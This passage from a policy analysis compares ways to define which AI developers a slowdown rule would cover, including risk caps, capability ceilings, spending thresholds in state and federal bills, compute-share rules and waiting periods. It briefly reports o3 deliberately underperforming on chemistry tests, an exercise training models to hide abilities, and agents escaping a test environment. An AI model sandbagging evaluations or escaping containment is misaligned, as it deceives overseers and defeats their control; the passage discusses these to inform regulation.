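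A company exactly at the cap has a 99 percent chance of getting through a month without catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that three such companies all get through 18 months, or 54 company-months, is 0.99^54, or about 58 percent. That leaves a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed over the same period implies a risk of about 2.5 percent per company per month, so each company would have to cut its risk by about 60 percent to meet the cap.

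The total depends heavily on how many companies are at the frontier. Using the same 18 months, and the narrowest and widest counts from the 2026 debate alongside the group's own:

| Companies at the 1% cap | Company-months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 30% |
| 3 | 54 | 42% |
| 5 | 90 | 60% |

To keep the total at 42 percent with five companies, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 0.6 percent a month. Any risk from developers outside the rule would add to that total.

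The length of the period matters as much. The example uses 18 months, the length of the transition at full speed, but a cap that works partly by slowing companies down would make the transition longer. If it took three years, three companies at 1 percent a month would together run a 66 percent risk. To keep the total at the 18-month figure of 42 percent, a regulator would have to halve the monthly cap. A limit on total risk up to a given milestone would avoid this problem, though companies would have to agree on how to share it.

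The AI Futures Project calls the threshold of 1 percent a month "enormously high" in one sense. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent monthly risk is roughly 14,000 times higher per hour, and the outcome would be far worse. The group defends the threshold by arguing that even 1 percent may be extremely difficult to achieve.

Unlike a training cap, a risk cap rewards companies for choosing safer methods. If a company switched to algorithms that were ten times less efficient but much safer, it would have more room to advance under a risk cap, whereas under a training cap it would only progress more slowly. A follower with weak models would also be well below the risk cap, so it wouldn't need an exemption.

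But a numerical risk cap depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies will press them for lower numbers, and a hostile government could press for higher ones against a company it dislikes. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, already publishes risk reports based on information from several companies, but the AI Futures Project notes that a recent one gave no numerical estimates of risk. Two of the group's own researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argued in November that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They were criticizing Amodei's plan, but their objection applies at least as strongly to a numerical risk cap.

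### A ceiling for everyone

The argument for a capability ceiling that binds everyone is that if a system is dangerous because of what it can do, it is just as dangerous when a follower builds it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose such a ceiling by barring any "person or entity" from developing or deploying a superintelligent system, according to the sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Companies that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

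Sanders and Casar changed the definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* before introducing the bill. Their September 3 summary included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced on September 23 instead included any system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the government.

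The earlier wording came close to describing systems that companies were already building. Fist and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, and software development alone covers a broad range of tasks. The later wording is further from describing current systems, but neither summary specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how to count domains. Other definitions use different thresholds. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes AI that can surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, combines superhuman performance with long-term autonomy and the potential to escape human control through self-modification, according to a summary on CongressDocket. A system that outperformed people in most domains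 but not all would be illegal under the September bill and fall outside the treaty's description.

The bill would also set a lower ceiling by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Read literally, a ban on the ability to deceive would cover many existing models, so the precursor clause could matter more in practice than the ban on superintelligence.

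Under a ceiling, a follower can catch up with the leader but never overtake it. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, a follower eight months behind catches up eight months later if it keeps up its pace. After that, companies compete on price, speed and products. A ceiling doesn't slow the leader until the leader reaches it. The bill's temporary pause on advanced development would cover that earlier period, but only for systems that meet certain technical requirements, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Developers below those requirements could therefore keep improving up to that level.

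Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and lower costs (ITIF, 2026). Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and stresses that the pause would not cover all AI. They disagree about whether the benefits require systems above the ceiling, and testing today's models can't settle that. The bill remains in committee and is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

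### What capability tests can miss

These rules all depend on tests, which come after training, when a dangerous model already exists and could be stolen. For example, OpenAI tightened security around Astra only once it had early evidence of possible critical hacking ability. Testing partly trained versions reduces this problem. The Sanders and Casar bill would also reduce it by requiring companies to submit development plans in advance, though these would contain forecasts rather than measurements.

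The strongest models are also often ones that outsiders have never seen, so tests of public models can underestimate the frontier by a wide margin. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, gave the leading public models the six problems from the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 13 of 42 points, too few for a bronze medal. Within days OpenAI announced a score of 35, enough for gold, from an experimental model that it did not plan to release for months.

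Even developers may not know what their unreleased systems can do. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July 2026 breach in which its agents escaped their test environment. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to see evaluations of all internal models, which would require evaluators inside the companies. It also proposes barring companies from using new models for AI research for nine months, which would help by giving them a reason to release models to the public before relying on them internally.

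The Olympiad also showed how much a result depends on the tester's effort. Soon after MathArena published its scores, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems without retraining it. They prompted it carefully and had it repeatedly check and correct its own solutions. The same model could therefore have landed above or below a line set at medal level. A legal test would have to specify how much time, computing power and tooling the testers must use, and leave a margin for users who try harder.

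Tests also become less informative as models improve. In the worked example for the Epoch index, a benchmark that separated models well at first could barely distinguish the best two. Anthropic had a similar problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because its tests could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company had not established that the model could do so. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated its cybersecurity tests, solving nearly all the problems in one standard set.

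Fist and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At the cybersecurity rate, a set of hacking tests with room for an eightfold improvement would last about 15 months. A regulator could keep writing harder tests, or could do as Anthropic did and treat a model as dangerous when the tests can no longer show that it is safe. The second policy would take the regulator less work, but it would slow down some harmless models.

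Finally, a slowdown rule gives developers a reason to want low scores. A company could train a model to do badly on the tests that decide whether the rule covers it. Some models have also underperformed without anyone training them to. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o3 had deliberately answered chemistry questions wrongly after reading in a document that models might not be deployed if they did too well.

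The AI Futures Project suggests keeping some tests private so that a developer cannot train a model to fail those questions. It would also have testers fine-tune models (train them a little further) on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability. Automated auditors would search the developer's research records for signs that it had trained a model to hide what it can do.

Some evidence supports the fine-tuning check. In a 2025 exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to hide abilities, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Further training consistently brought back the hidden abilities, even when the testers had only a single correct example of the task. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that anyone had cheated. A capability line does not require that proof, because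 if a little extra training is enough to take a model over the line, a customer or thief with access to the weights could do the same training.

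## Drawing the line around companies

A company line covers a developer based on what the developer earns or spends. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test, but would find it much harder to hide a billion dollars of spending from its accountants, investors and the tax authorities.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the main argument for this approach. Ball co-wrote it before joining the US Office of Science and Technology Policy. The paper proposes that a law on frontier AI should apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passes a set amount. It counts five to ten US firms that build frontier systems.

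### Banks, drugs and AI developers

American law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, with duties that depend partly on their size, because their products change quickly and differ from firm to firm. It regulates medicines one product at a time, because drugs take years to develop, the process barely changes from year to year, and almost nothing a company does after a pill ships can make it more dangerous. A bank's procedures, however, can fail at any time and quickly make a safe product risky.

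Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer resembles the bank. They write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". A developer keeps running its models after release, connects them to new tools and defends them against new attacks, so its conduct affects their safety long after training.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method from a careless developer, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor its models. A developer might also own one model that acts skilfully on its own but knows no dangerous biology, and a weaker model that knows some. Each could be fairly safe alone, and the risk would come from using them together. A law that examines models one at a time could miss all these cases.

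A law about models also has to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly retrain and combine old ones. Under a company-based law, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running, and whenever it makes a decision likely to greatly increase capability, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

Compute thresholds raise a similar puzzle. Suppose a covered model finds a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a stronger model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should be covered because a covered model helped invent it, and what the answer should be if humans did half the work. They expect states to disagree.

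Another objection to triggers based on dangerous abilities is that a developer could stay outside the law by not testing for them. A spending trigger removes this incentive to avoid testing, because the developer's own test results don't affect whether the law applies.

Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending matters for a slowdown rule because it lets a regulator act before a company trains anything. They offer the figure only as an illustration, but expect a threshold based on company spending to need updating less often than one based on models.

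### The objections they answer

A company might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them passes the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt to evade the rule would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that a company well behind the frontier might one day build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If only a few such companies existed, a separate company-based rule could cover them. If there were many, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan would at least invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with help from frontier models.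 They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

The laws they had in mind would mostly require disclosure, perhaps with audits or closer supervision. The objection is stronger against a slowdown, because a company the rule misses can overtake the ones it holds back.

### One test in three states

Legislators have mostly combined the two approaches, using a compute threshold to identify the developers of frontier models and a financial threshold to identify the large ones. California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that President Biden's executive order introduced. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.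 A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but it acknowledged that such companies might later pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation might then be needed.

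The law's revenue figure includes everything the corporate group earns, so a supermarket chain's grocery sales count as much as a chatbot's subscriptions. Its compute test refers to the operations that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", so a small firm that downloads another developer's very large model and retrains it slightly probably doesn't become a frontier developer.

The New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025), as the governor first signed it in December 2025, had no revenue threshold. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, calculated at average US cloud prices. It also counted a model distilled from one of these if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total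 on compute for training frontier models.

The distillation clause would mainly have covered the smaller versions that large developers distil from their own models. It would have done little to bind followers that copy a leader's model, because only large developers had duties. A firm that distilled a rival's model for $7 million would have had a frontier model but no obligations unless it went on to spend more than $100 million on such models.

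New York's governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act with legislators and signed them on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new revenue threshold as identical to California's. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) omits the distillation clause and a ban on deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Fines apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones still have reporting duties but face no fine under the Act for ignoring them. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

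On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state to adopt such a law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps both of California's figures and requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2028.

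### Federal bills and a shift towards spending

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definitions largely followed the state laws, but it added a revenue threshold for "frontier developers", which state laws define by compute alone. A company with a very large model and little revenue could therefore have fallen outside even this basic category.

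The two representatives took a different approach in the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced with four colleagues on July 23. The bill has three tiers. Each requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the upper two add financial tests that cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
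|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual auditor; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess safety continuously and report at least every six months |

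A company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to enter a tier. The middle tier's revenue test averages less than $17 million a year, so spending mostly determines which companies are in it. The top tier requires average yearly revenue of about $1.7 billion and average yearly spending of about $3.3 billion. Spending includes the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts. The definition doesn't list the cost of running models for customers.

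The 36-month window moves forward every month, so a company that grows quickly enters a higher tier soon after it passes the thresholds. Under the state laws, by contrast, a developer whose revenue jumps in February stays below the revenue line until the following January. But the long window also means that companies leave a tier slowly. A developer that spent exactly $10 billion during 2026 and nothing afterwards would still meet the top tier's spending test in January 2029.

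The bill would also bar states from setting their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan identifies the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that clause. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Anthropic's policy framework requires a company to meet only one of two size tests, while the FRONTIER Act requires both. Under the framework, a company is large enough to be covered if it has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on research. A start-up with no customers can therefore qualify through its research spending, and a supermarket chain's grocery sales don't count toward the revenue test.

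The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, lists its signatories by name instead of using a numerical test. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to the first deadlines under it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. A list makes clear which companies are covered, and it can include a company like Nvidia that is better known for its chips than its models. But a voluntary list binds only the companies that agree to join, and someone has to notice when a new company belongs on it.

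None of these laws, bills or commitments imposes a slowdown. A company that publishes its framework, passes its audits and reports its incidents may improve its models as fast as it likes. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, since it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew the final order after a new finding. The power would apply to every tier, so it depends on the model's compute and danger, not the company's size.

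### Four invented companies

Anyone drafting a slowdown rule from one of these tests would need to know which companies it would hold back. Four hypothetical companies illustrate the question. The leader has the best model and a large business selling access to it. The start-up has raised several billion dollars, is a few months behind the leader and has not sold anything yet. The conglomerate is a very large retailer whose model is more than a year behind the leader's. The distiller is a small firm that trained its model on the leader's outputs and nearly matches the leader on most capability tests.

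| | Largest training run (FLOP) | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending last year | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10^27 | $10 billion | $16 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^26 | None | None | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Conglomerate | 2 × 10^26 | $60 billion | $170 billion | $0.8 billion | $2 billion |
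| Distiller | 10^25 | $40 million | $60 million | $60 million | $100 million |

Suppose also that only $100 million of the conglomerate's revenue comes from AI, and that none of the companies plans to change its spending this year. At the training prices Heim and Koessler gave, the largest runs of the start-up and the conglomerate cost about $140 million each, and the distiller's largest run costs about $7 million.

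| Test | Leader | Start-up | Conglomerate | Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Covered | Covered | Free | Free |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Free |
| California, Illinois and amended RAISE Act | Full duties | Lighter duties | Full duties | Free |
| FRONTIER Act | Top tier | Bottom tier | Middle tier | Free |
| Anthropic's size test | Covered | Covered | Free | Free |

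The state test puts the conglomerate in the same class as the leader because of its shops, although its model is the weakest of the four. For a disclosure law this is a small mistake, since a company of that size can easily pay for a framework and an auditor. In a slowdown rule, the same test would hold back a company more than a year behind the leader, while the start-up, which is much closer, continued at full speed.

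The FRONTIER Act's top tier is the only line that separates the leader from the other three companies, so on these figures it would make the best slowdown rule for binding the leader and letting others catch up. But under its revenue test, the start-up could spend $10 billion or $20 billion over three years, overtake the leader and remain in the bottom tier if it kept its best model for internal use and sold almost nothing. A company pursuing recursive self-improvement might do that. Dropping the revenue test, or letting a company qualify by meeting either test, as Anthropic does, would close this loophole.

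None of the tests covers the distiller, though its model is the second strongest. The original RAISE Act would have classed the model as a frontier model, but not the firm as a large developer. Changing the dollar threshold wouldn't help much, since one low enough to cover a firm that spends $60 million a year would also cover hundreds of ordinary software companies. Leaving the distiller free does little to speed up the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. But if the concern is what someone could do with a model as strong as the leader's, the distiller's small size doesn't reduce the risk.

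### Minimum shares of compute

Drawing the line around companies suits a slowdown that limits how a developer uses its resources as a whole. The clearest example is the AI Futures Project's proposed allocation rule, which would require at least 70 percent of a company's compute to go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research. That rule can't be applied until someone decides which companies it covers. The proposal refers throughout to frontier AI companies but includes no test for identifying them.

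The customer share lets a company keep earning money while it slows down, but it leaves loopholes. A company could have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buy the data back, or it could train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban covered companies from doing either. Auditors inside the company would check that the compute it reports as customer service really serves customers. The group thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties.

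The safety share is harder to police, because much research improves both safety and capability, and the company understands its own work far better than any regulator does. The group would make companies publish the results and, with limited exceptions, the code, so a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. But a company that has to publish everything may avoid testing its most advanced methods, which would make the safety research less relevant to the systems that need it. The AI Futures Project would therefore let safety researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold details. It would start the share at about 5 percent, small enough to be harmless even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it towards 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to be working. Companies could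 also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

One weakness is that the percentages are fixed. The AI Futures Project expects fixed percentages to provide most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. It would prefer to gain that time later, when systems are more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research, so it wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the percentages accordingly.

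The invented leader has enough customers to use 70 percent of its compute, or can probably find them by cutting prices. The invented start-up has no customers, so if the rule covered it, it would have to find some very quickly or leave most of its chips idle, which would be close to a shutdown. A revenue test therefore makes some sense after all, at least for this kind of slowdown, because it exempts companies that could not comply. It might be better to cover the start-up based on its spending but give it a year or two to build up a customer base, with a ceiling on its research compute in the meantime.

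The conglomerate uses most of its AI compute to forecast sales and help its own staff. Drafters would have to decide whether that counts as serving outside customers. If it doesn't, a retailer would have to start selling AI services to keep using its own models.

### Just below the line

Suppose the allocation rule covers every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing AI and, for simplicity, that all of this spending goes to compute. A leader that buys $10 billion of compute a year may use 5 percent of it, or $500 million worth, to improve its models. A company just below the line spends $950 million on improving its own, almost twice as much.

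If the leader's published safety research is worth another $500 million to each company that reads it, the leader's total rises to the equivalent of $1 billion and the smaller company's to as much as $1.45 billion.

If the smaller company grew and spent $1.05 billion on compute, the rule would cut what it could spend on improving its models to about $53 million. It would need a compute budget of $19 billion before its 5 percent allowance reached $950 million again. A sensible company would therefore stay just below the line and spend its money on the work that the leader can't do. It could also become one of the leader's customers. The leader must sell 70 percent of its compute, and the smaller company could use the leader's models to write code, design experiments and generate training data, unless the leader's terms prevented it. The bans on buying outside data and training on customer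 records don't stop this, because they apply only to the covered company. Researchers at the leader who wanted more compute for their experiments would also have a reason to move to the smaller company.

A rule that lets others catch up is supposed to achieve some of this. But the followers keep their advantage after they have caught up. A developer spending $950 million a year could take the lead and remain outside the rule.

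A drafter could remove the sudden drop by copying income tax, which charges the higher rate only on income above a threshold. Each company could use its first $1 billion of compute as it liked, and the 70 and 25 percent minimums would apply only to the rest. The leader could then spend $1.45 billion on improving its models, and the company that grew to $1.05 billion could spend just over $1 billion. A follower would lose nothing by growing, and it could come close to the leader's research budget without passing it. This would weaken the slowdown, since the leader would have almost three times as much compute for improving its models as under the original rule. A simpler compromise, based on the FRONTIER Act's tiers, would set lower minimums for companies in the middle tier than in the top one.

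Drafters also have to avoid basing coverage on something the rule limits. Once the leader obeys the allocation rule, its spending on improving models falls to $500 million. If safety research doesn't count as development, that is below the $1 billion line, and the leader would no longer be covered the following year. It could then speed up until its spending brought it under the rule again. A 36-month window would delay this cycle but not prevent it. A test based on revenue, or on the total compute a company controls, would avoid it, because the rule pushes a covered company towards more customers and doesn't take away its chips.

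## Drawing the line relative to the current leader

A relative line measures every developer against the best existing model, so it moves when a better model appears, without anyone amending a figure. A company that overtakes the leaders comes under the rule however little it spends. This approach best fits the aim of binding the leaders and letting others catch up.

### Months, points or places

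Drafters could measure the distance from the leader in months, and cover any developer whose best model is at least as good as the best model anyone had, say, six months ago. They could instead measure it in points on a general index such as Epoch AI's, and cover any developer within a set number of points of the top score. Or they could rank developers by their best models and cover the top two or three.

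A line drawn in months behind the leader is equivalent to one drawn in index points while the leader improves at a steady pace. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so six months equaled about seven points. If a slowdown rule halves that pace, seven points become a year's progress. A follower that stays seven points behind the leader will eventually be a year behind instead of six months, so a six-month line would no longer bind it, but a seven-point line still would. If progress speeds up, six months covers more points, so a line in months would bind weaker developers than its drafters expected.

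A ranking doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between companies. If the leader is two years ahead of everyone else, a rule that binds the top three still slows two companies that are far behind. If six companies are level, it slows three of them and leaves three equally capable ones unrestricted.

### "Match or exceed"

Governments have described the frontier in relative terms since 2023. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) quotes the UK government's definition from that year, which covered highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Read literally, this excludes any model even slightly weaker than those, but the definition doesn't say how many models count as "most advanced". The line would be the second-best model if two count, or the tenth-best if ten do.

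"Today's" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the day of writing or the day of reading. The difference hardly matters in a policy paper, but in a statute it determines whether the line moves. California's May 2024 draft of SB 1047 fixed the line by comparing new models with a 2024 model.

The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also compares a model with the most advanced models and names no year, so it moves as models improve. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, even if it is far behind the leader, and this figure does not update automatically. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the European Commission may amend the figure and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve. When the Commission designates a model, it must consider seven criteria, including the number of parameters,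 the size of the dataset and benchmark results. Of these, benchmark results come closest to measuring the distance from the leader. The Act never states how large that distance may be, which a company can accept if the consequence is extra testing, but not if it is a limit on its research.

Few published slowdown proposals use a relative test to decide which developers to cover. The most useful legal wording comes from comments on the scope of frontier AI laws in general. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest that a legislature limit future updates of such a law to models that "represent the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" and models that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. The words "in at least one domain" would let a regulator include the best biology model even if its general score were mediocre.

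Other proposals use comparisons with rivals for different purposes. Amodei wrote in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, which limits how long a slowdown can last. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how big that lead would have to be and getting no clear answer. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according to Rodriguez in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, so that comparison can only loosen the company's duties.

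A relative line could enforce Amodei's limit automatically, depending on whose models set the line. Suppose a US rule measures companies against the best model in the world. If an unrestricted Chinese developer moves ahead by more than the margin, the rule no longer binds the American companies, and they may speed up again. If the rule instead measures them against the best American model, they stay bound however far ahead the Chinese developer gets.

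### Five developers under three lines

Suppose five invented developers, A to E, each normally gain three points a quarter on a capability index. A slowdown rule cuts any developer it covers to one point a quarter, and a regulator reviews the scores every three months. The regulator could use any of these lines:

- The points line covers developers within six points of the top score.
- The months line covers developers that have reached the top score of six months earlier.
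- The top-two line covers the two highest-scoring developers, plus any that tie with them.

A starts at 180 and was at 174 six months earlier, so the points line and the months line both begin at 174. At first, all three lines cover only A and B.

| Developer | At the start | Points line, after 15 months | Months line, after 15 months | Top-two line, after 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180, covered | 185, covered | 185, covered | 185, covered |
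| B | 177, covered | 182, covered | 184, covered | 184, free |
| C | 172, free | 179, covered | 183, covered | 185, covered |
| D | 170, free | 179, covered | 183, covered | 185, covered |
| E | 160, free | 175, free | 175, free | 175, free |

Without a rule, A would have reached 195. All three lines therefore slow the frontier by the same amount over this period, but they affect competition very differently.

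Under the points line, C and D come within six points of A in the first six months. The rule then holds them to A's speed, so they stay six points behind for as long as it lasts. A points line with one limit for everybody therefore never lets followers catch up with the leader. A drafter could fix this by giving newly covered followers a looser limit. If C and D could gain two points a quarter inside the margin, they would draw level with A in six quarters.

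A line set in months lets C and D get much closer to A than a line set in points does. Once A has slowed down, six months of its progress equals only two points instead of six, so C and D can get within two points of A before the rule holds them to A's speed. A line set in months is therefore probably better for letting followers catch up.

Under the top-two line, C and D catch up with A. But B, which started in second place, has dropped out of the top two, so the rule no longer covers it. In the next quarter B gains three points while the other three gain one each, which puts B in the lead with 187. When several companies are this close together, defining the frontier by rank weakens the slowdown, because one of them is often free to move ahead at full speed.

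### Waiting periods and model-age rules

Some of the 2026 proposals require a time lag between the newest model and the models a company may use for AI research. This works like a relative line, because the limit moves forward as better models arrive.

The AI Futures Project's rule is a nine-month limit on the age of models used for AI research, while Amodei's is a waiting period. His clause, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), would let a qualified agency substantially lengthen the initial 60 to 90 days for a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Only research meant to make future models more capable has to wait.

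At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, a nine-month-old model is 10.5 points behind the newest one. Waiting 90 days means giving up about 3.5 points of research help, waiting 60 days about 2.3, and waiting 14 days about half a point.

These rules take more research help away from a leader than from a follower. Suppose the leader has finished a model that scores 180, and a follower six months behind has one that scores 173. If the nine-month rule binds only the leader, its researchers have to use a model that scores 169.5, which is worse than the follower's. If the rule binds both, the best of its own models that the follower can use scores 162.5. But the leader has probably put its nine-month-old model on sale by then, and the follower can rent it unless the leader's terms forbid research use. Both companies then work with a model that scores 169.5, so the leader has lost 10.5 points of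 help and the follower only 3.5.

Amodei's clause and Anthropic's commitment also apply only when a company advances the frontier, which followers rarely do. A company six months behind would not have to wait after finishing a new model. Because the wait restricts the use of a model in research but not its sale, the follower might even use the leader's new model for its own research while the leader waits. Amodei's clause would bar anyone from using the new model to improve "future frontier AI models". That stops the follower only if its next model counts as a frontier model, so the clause still needs a definition of the frontier.

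The AI Futures Project expects the model-age rule to allow faster progress than its compute allocation rule while AI is weak, and slower progress once AI is strong. A weak model adds little to research, so losing the latest one slows research only slightly. The group also likes the rule because it delays when a model could sabotage research or align the next model to itself. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to hardly slow progress.

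The shorter waits would delay advanced AI by months at most. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is small because researchers would keep working with the latest model available to them, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, assuming the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Amodei had hoped that pacing would give an extra year or two.

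If the leader is delayed by 126 days and a follower keeps to its own schedule, the follower closes about four months of the gap. But the follower may also be delayed if it depends on learning from the leader's models.

A waiting rule also needs someone to check what the new model is doing. The AI Futures Project would have auditors decide whether a model's activity counts as AI research. It would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its 14-day wait, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that the company decides what falls under those headings. A company could also run the new model on chips that nobody monitors. For this reason, Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), auditors cannot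 verify a delay on internal use without an audited account of all the company's compute. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes a log of which model ran each internal job and which AI research jobs that model launched. An auditor could search the log for any model used too early.

### When the best model is secret

A relative line depends on the leader's score, and the leader may not have released its best model. Leaving out unreleased models can change the measured rate of progress a good deal. METR, which had deep access to Anthropic, found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue the rate had barely changed apart from one jump.

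A leader that keeps its best model secret can bring a competitor under the rule. In the example, suppose A has an unreleased model that scores 184. The points line should then be at 178, which would leave B free at 177. A regulator who sees only public models would put the line at 174 and slow B down. A follower can avoid the rule by keeping its best model secret. If D has an unreleased model that scores 178, its public score of 170 keeps it free.

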